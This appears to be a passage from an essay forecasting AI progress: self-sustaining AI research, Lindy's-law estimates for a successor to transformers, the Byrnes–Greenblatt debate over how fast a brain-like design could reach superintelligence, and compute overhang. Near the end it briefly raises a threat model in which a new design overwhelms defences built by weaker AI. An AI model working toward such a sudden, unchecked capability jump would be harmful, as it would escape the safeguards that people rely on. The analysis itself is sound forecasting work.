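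The companies reported these figures about themselves, and most of the figures measure activity rather than results. An agent can run many experiments or write a lot of code without discovering much. A warning in a share filing is also weak evidence, because companies have legal reasons to mention risks that may never happen. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast is more useful, since it comes from outside the company and measures results.

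Even a large speed-up doesn't show that the process can sustain itself. Suppose AI research produces a 10% gain, and each gain helps to produce another *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.6, the gains shrink from 10% to 6% to 3.6% and so on, adding up to 25% in total. If *k* is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last. The early acceleration could look much the same in both cases.

Several findings suggest that AI research can't yet sustain itself. OpenAI's agents still often needed help with longer tasks, and the models METR tested couldn't design a useful evaluation. The labs have also kept buying more chips, so nobody knows whether progress would keep accelerating if only the AI researchers improved. These are reasons to doubt that a runaway process has begun, but they are weak evidence about whether one could begin in a year or two.

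For now, this kind of help probably speeds up improvements to language models more than the invention of a successor. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools for whoever invents the next design, much like earlier programming software. Agents could still help by testing thousands of unusual designs. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so small tests might miss the best design.

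A more unusual possibility is that AI could write a model's parameters directly. In November, researchers led by an MIT student claimed that GPT-6 Astra had fixed a fault in a small language model by editing its parameters, which raised its score on a maths test sixfold. Astra also wrote the parameters of a model that could play the board game Go. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* notes that these models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who wasn't involved, thinks Astra probably managed this only because it had learned from similar experiments by people.

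### How long the wait might be

Scott Alexander estimates the wait for a new paradigm in his Astral Codex Ten essay using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If an approach is *a* years old, the chance that no successor has come after *t* more years is

P(no successor) = a / (a + t)

The chance is 50% when t = a, so the median wait equals the approach's current age. It is 75% when t = a/3, which means there is a 25% chance of a successor by then. Alexander dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen:

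| Size of advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Like deep learning | about 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The formula follows from assuming that now is a random moment in the approach's period of dominance. No successor will arrive for another *t* years only if the share of that period already passed is at most a/(a + t). At a random moment, every share is equally likely, so the chance of this is also a/(a + t).

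The assumption that people are asking at a random moment is weak. They are asking about a successor now because language models have become so successful. The rule also ignores everything researchers know about the alternatives, and its answer depends heavily on which past advance they choose for comparison. For example, someone who thought AGI needed only another advance like written reasoning, which dates from 2024, would get a median of two years.

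The forecast date also gets later the longer we go without a comparable advance. In 2020, when the transformer was three years old, the rule would have given even odds of one by 2023. In 2026 it gives even odds by 2035. The rule would also have given a one-in-three chance in 2020 of no such advance by 2026, so the absence of one doesn't refute it, but the shift in dates shows how little we can learn from a single forecast.

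Alexander expects a shorter wait than the rule gives. New discoveries may get harder to find, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this, and the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. That growth is weaker evidence for a short wait if most of the new researchers work on language models. Byrnes instead looked at the state of the research, and guessed in 2025 that superintelligence from a new paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. For an advance like the transformer, Alexander's rule gives only about a 38% chance of a wait in that range, because it allows for much shorter and much longer waits.

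### How suddenly a new design could become powerful

Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like design starts producing impressive results, it might take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. *AI 2027* implies millions of person-years for a similar step with language models. Byrnes estimates that the step would take two years or less with a brain-like design, and thinks a single training run could be enough.

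His main reason is that human intelligence seems to have a fairly simple core. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, which didn't need an upgrade for each one. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does most of this with one general learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out.

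He also thinks that imitation gives language models many human abilities early but makes it harder to go far beyond them. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, so it would be unimpressive for a long time, but if it could reach human understanding that way, it could probably keep improving. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which took a lot of work to get to a skilled human level and very little more to get far beyond any human.

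Ryan Greenblatt replied that weaker versions of a new design would come first. Researchers wouldn't discover the most efficient form of the brain's algorithm immediately, and an early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses to become an expert. Companies would run these inefficient versions on large clusters and probably combine them with language models or train them on human text to get useful results sooner. Greenblatt expects someone to have automated large parts of AI research on a much bigger machine more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

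He also used Go to estimate the gap between skilled and strongly superhuman players. He defined a skilled player as two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one as about 7.5, a gap of 5.5. In AlphaZero-like systems, ten times the compute added roughly two to four standard deviations of skill, so he estimated that closing the gap would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase at the point where AI matches the best people. If that rate held across the whole gap, closing it would take 10^(5.5/1.2), or about 40,000 times as much compute.

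Byrnes doubted that imitation would smooth the transition. He thought mixing it into a brain-like learner would interfere with how the system learned, so the result would be no better than a language model. He compared language models to the Go programs before DeepMind's, which played decently but could not have reached the top level. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy implies language models will automate much human work first. By the same analogy, their replacement will then need a year or two and vast computing resources to overtake the best people, which is quite different from a superintelligence emerging unexpectedly in someone's basement.

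Another participant argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were useful on their own. But researchers wouldn't necessarily find the parts in the order evolution did. Someone copying a steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

Byrnes is right that the brain proves a much more efficient learner is possible, but that doesn't prove the first working copy would be nearly finished. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a guess about an algorithm nobody has seen. Gwern's essay also gives some reason for doubt, since the brain-inspired learning rules researchers have tried so far do no better than the standard method for training neural networks. Greenblatt's view fits the history of AI better, although a game with fixed rules is weak evidence of how quickly AI would improve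 at everything else.

### What existing data centres would add

Byrnes and Greenblatt were partly measuring different things. A step could need 300 times as much compute but very few person-years if a lab already had the chips and only had to enlarge its training run. How quickly the lab could take that step would then depend on how many data centres it had built for language models.

If training runs kept growing threefold a year, a lab that had to wait for new chips would need about three years to increase its compute 30-fold and about five to increase it 300-fold. But if the lab's first system at a skilled human level used only 1% of its chips, the lab could increase that system's compute a hundredfold as soon as it was willing to move the other 99% from language models. Greenblatt acknowledged that scaling up could be fast if large data centres were already available.

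Continued scaling therefore doesn't prevent an overhang, because it doesn't use up chips. A training run occupies chips for a few months, and afterwards they can run a different algorithm. If a new design were 100 times as efficient as the transformer, even labs that had been using every chip they owned would suddenly have a hundredfold overhang. If computing capacity tripled each year for three more years, that design would have 27 times as much hardware as it would have had if construction had stopped.

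Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if GPT-4 is the comparison. A small company could afford that, so if he is right, data centres would hardly matter for training. They would matter more for running the system once it was trained, because Byrnes expects there to be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems.

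The hardware would transfer only partly. Companies designed these chips for the calculations that transformers do, and a very different algorithm might use them inefficiently. Chips also age, so a successor that arrived in 2040 would gain little from those installed in 2026. If LeCun's bubble burst, companies would buy fewer new chips, but existing ones would probably become cheaper to rent, which would help anyone with a better algorithm but little money.

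Scaling could also make the jump less dangerous. Better language models might have improved computer security or helped with alignment research by the time a new design arrived, and the new design would have a smaller advantage over them. Byrnes doubts this would be enough, because he expects the new systems to overwhelm anything that weaker AI had built. Greenblatt's gradual transition would leave more time for these defences to help.

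The possibility of a more efficient algorithm is a serious problem for someone who supports scaling mainly to prevent a sudden jump. Scaling leaves less room for a sudden jump in language models, but it also increases the computing power available to whatever replaces them. A limit on training runs wouldn't solve this if companies kept building data centres, so a government worried about a new architecture would also have to consider limiting the growth of computing capacity.
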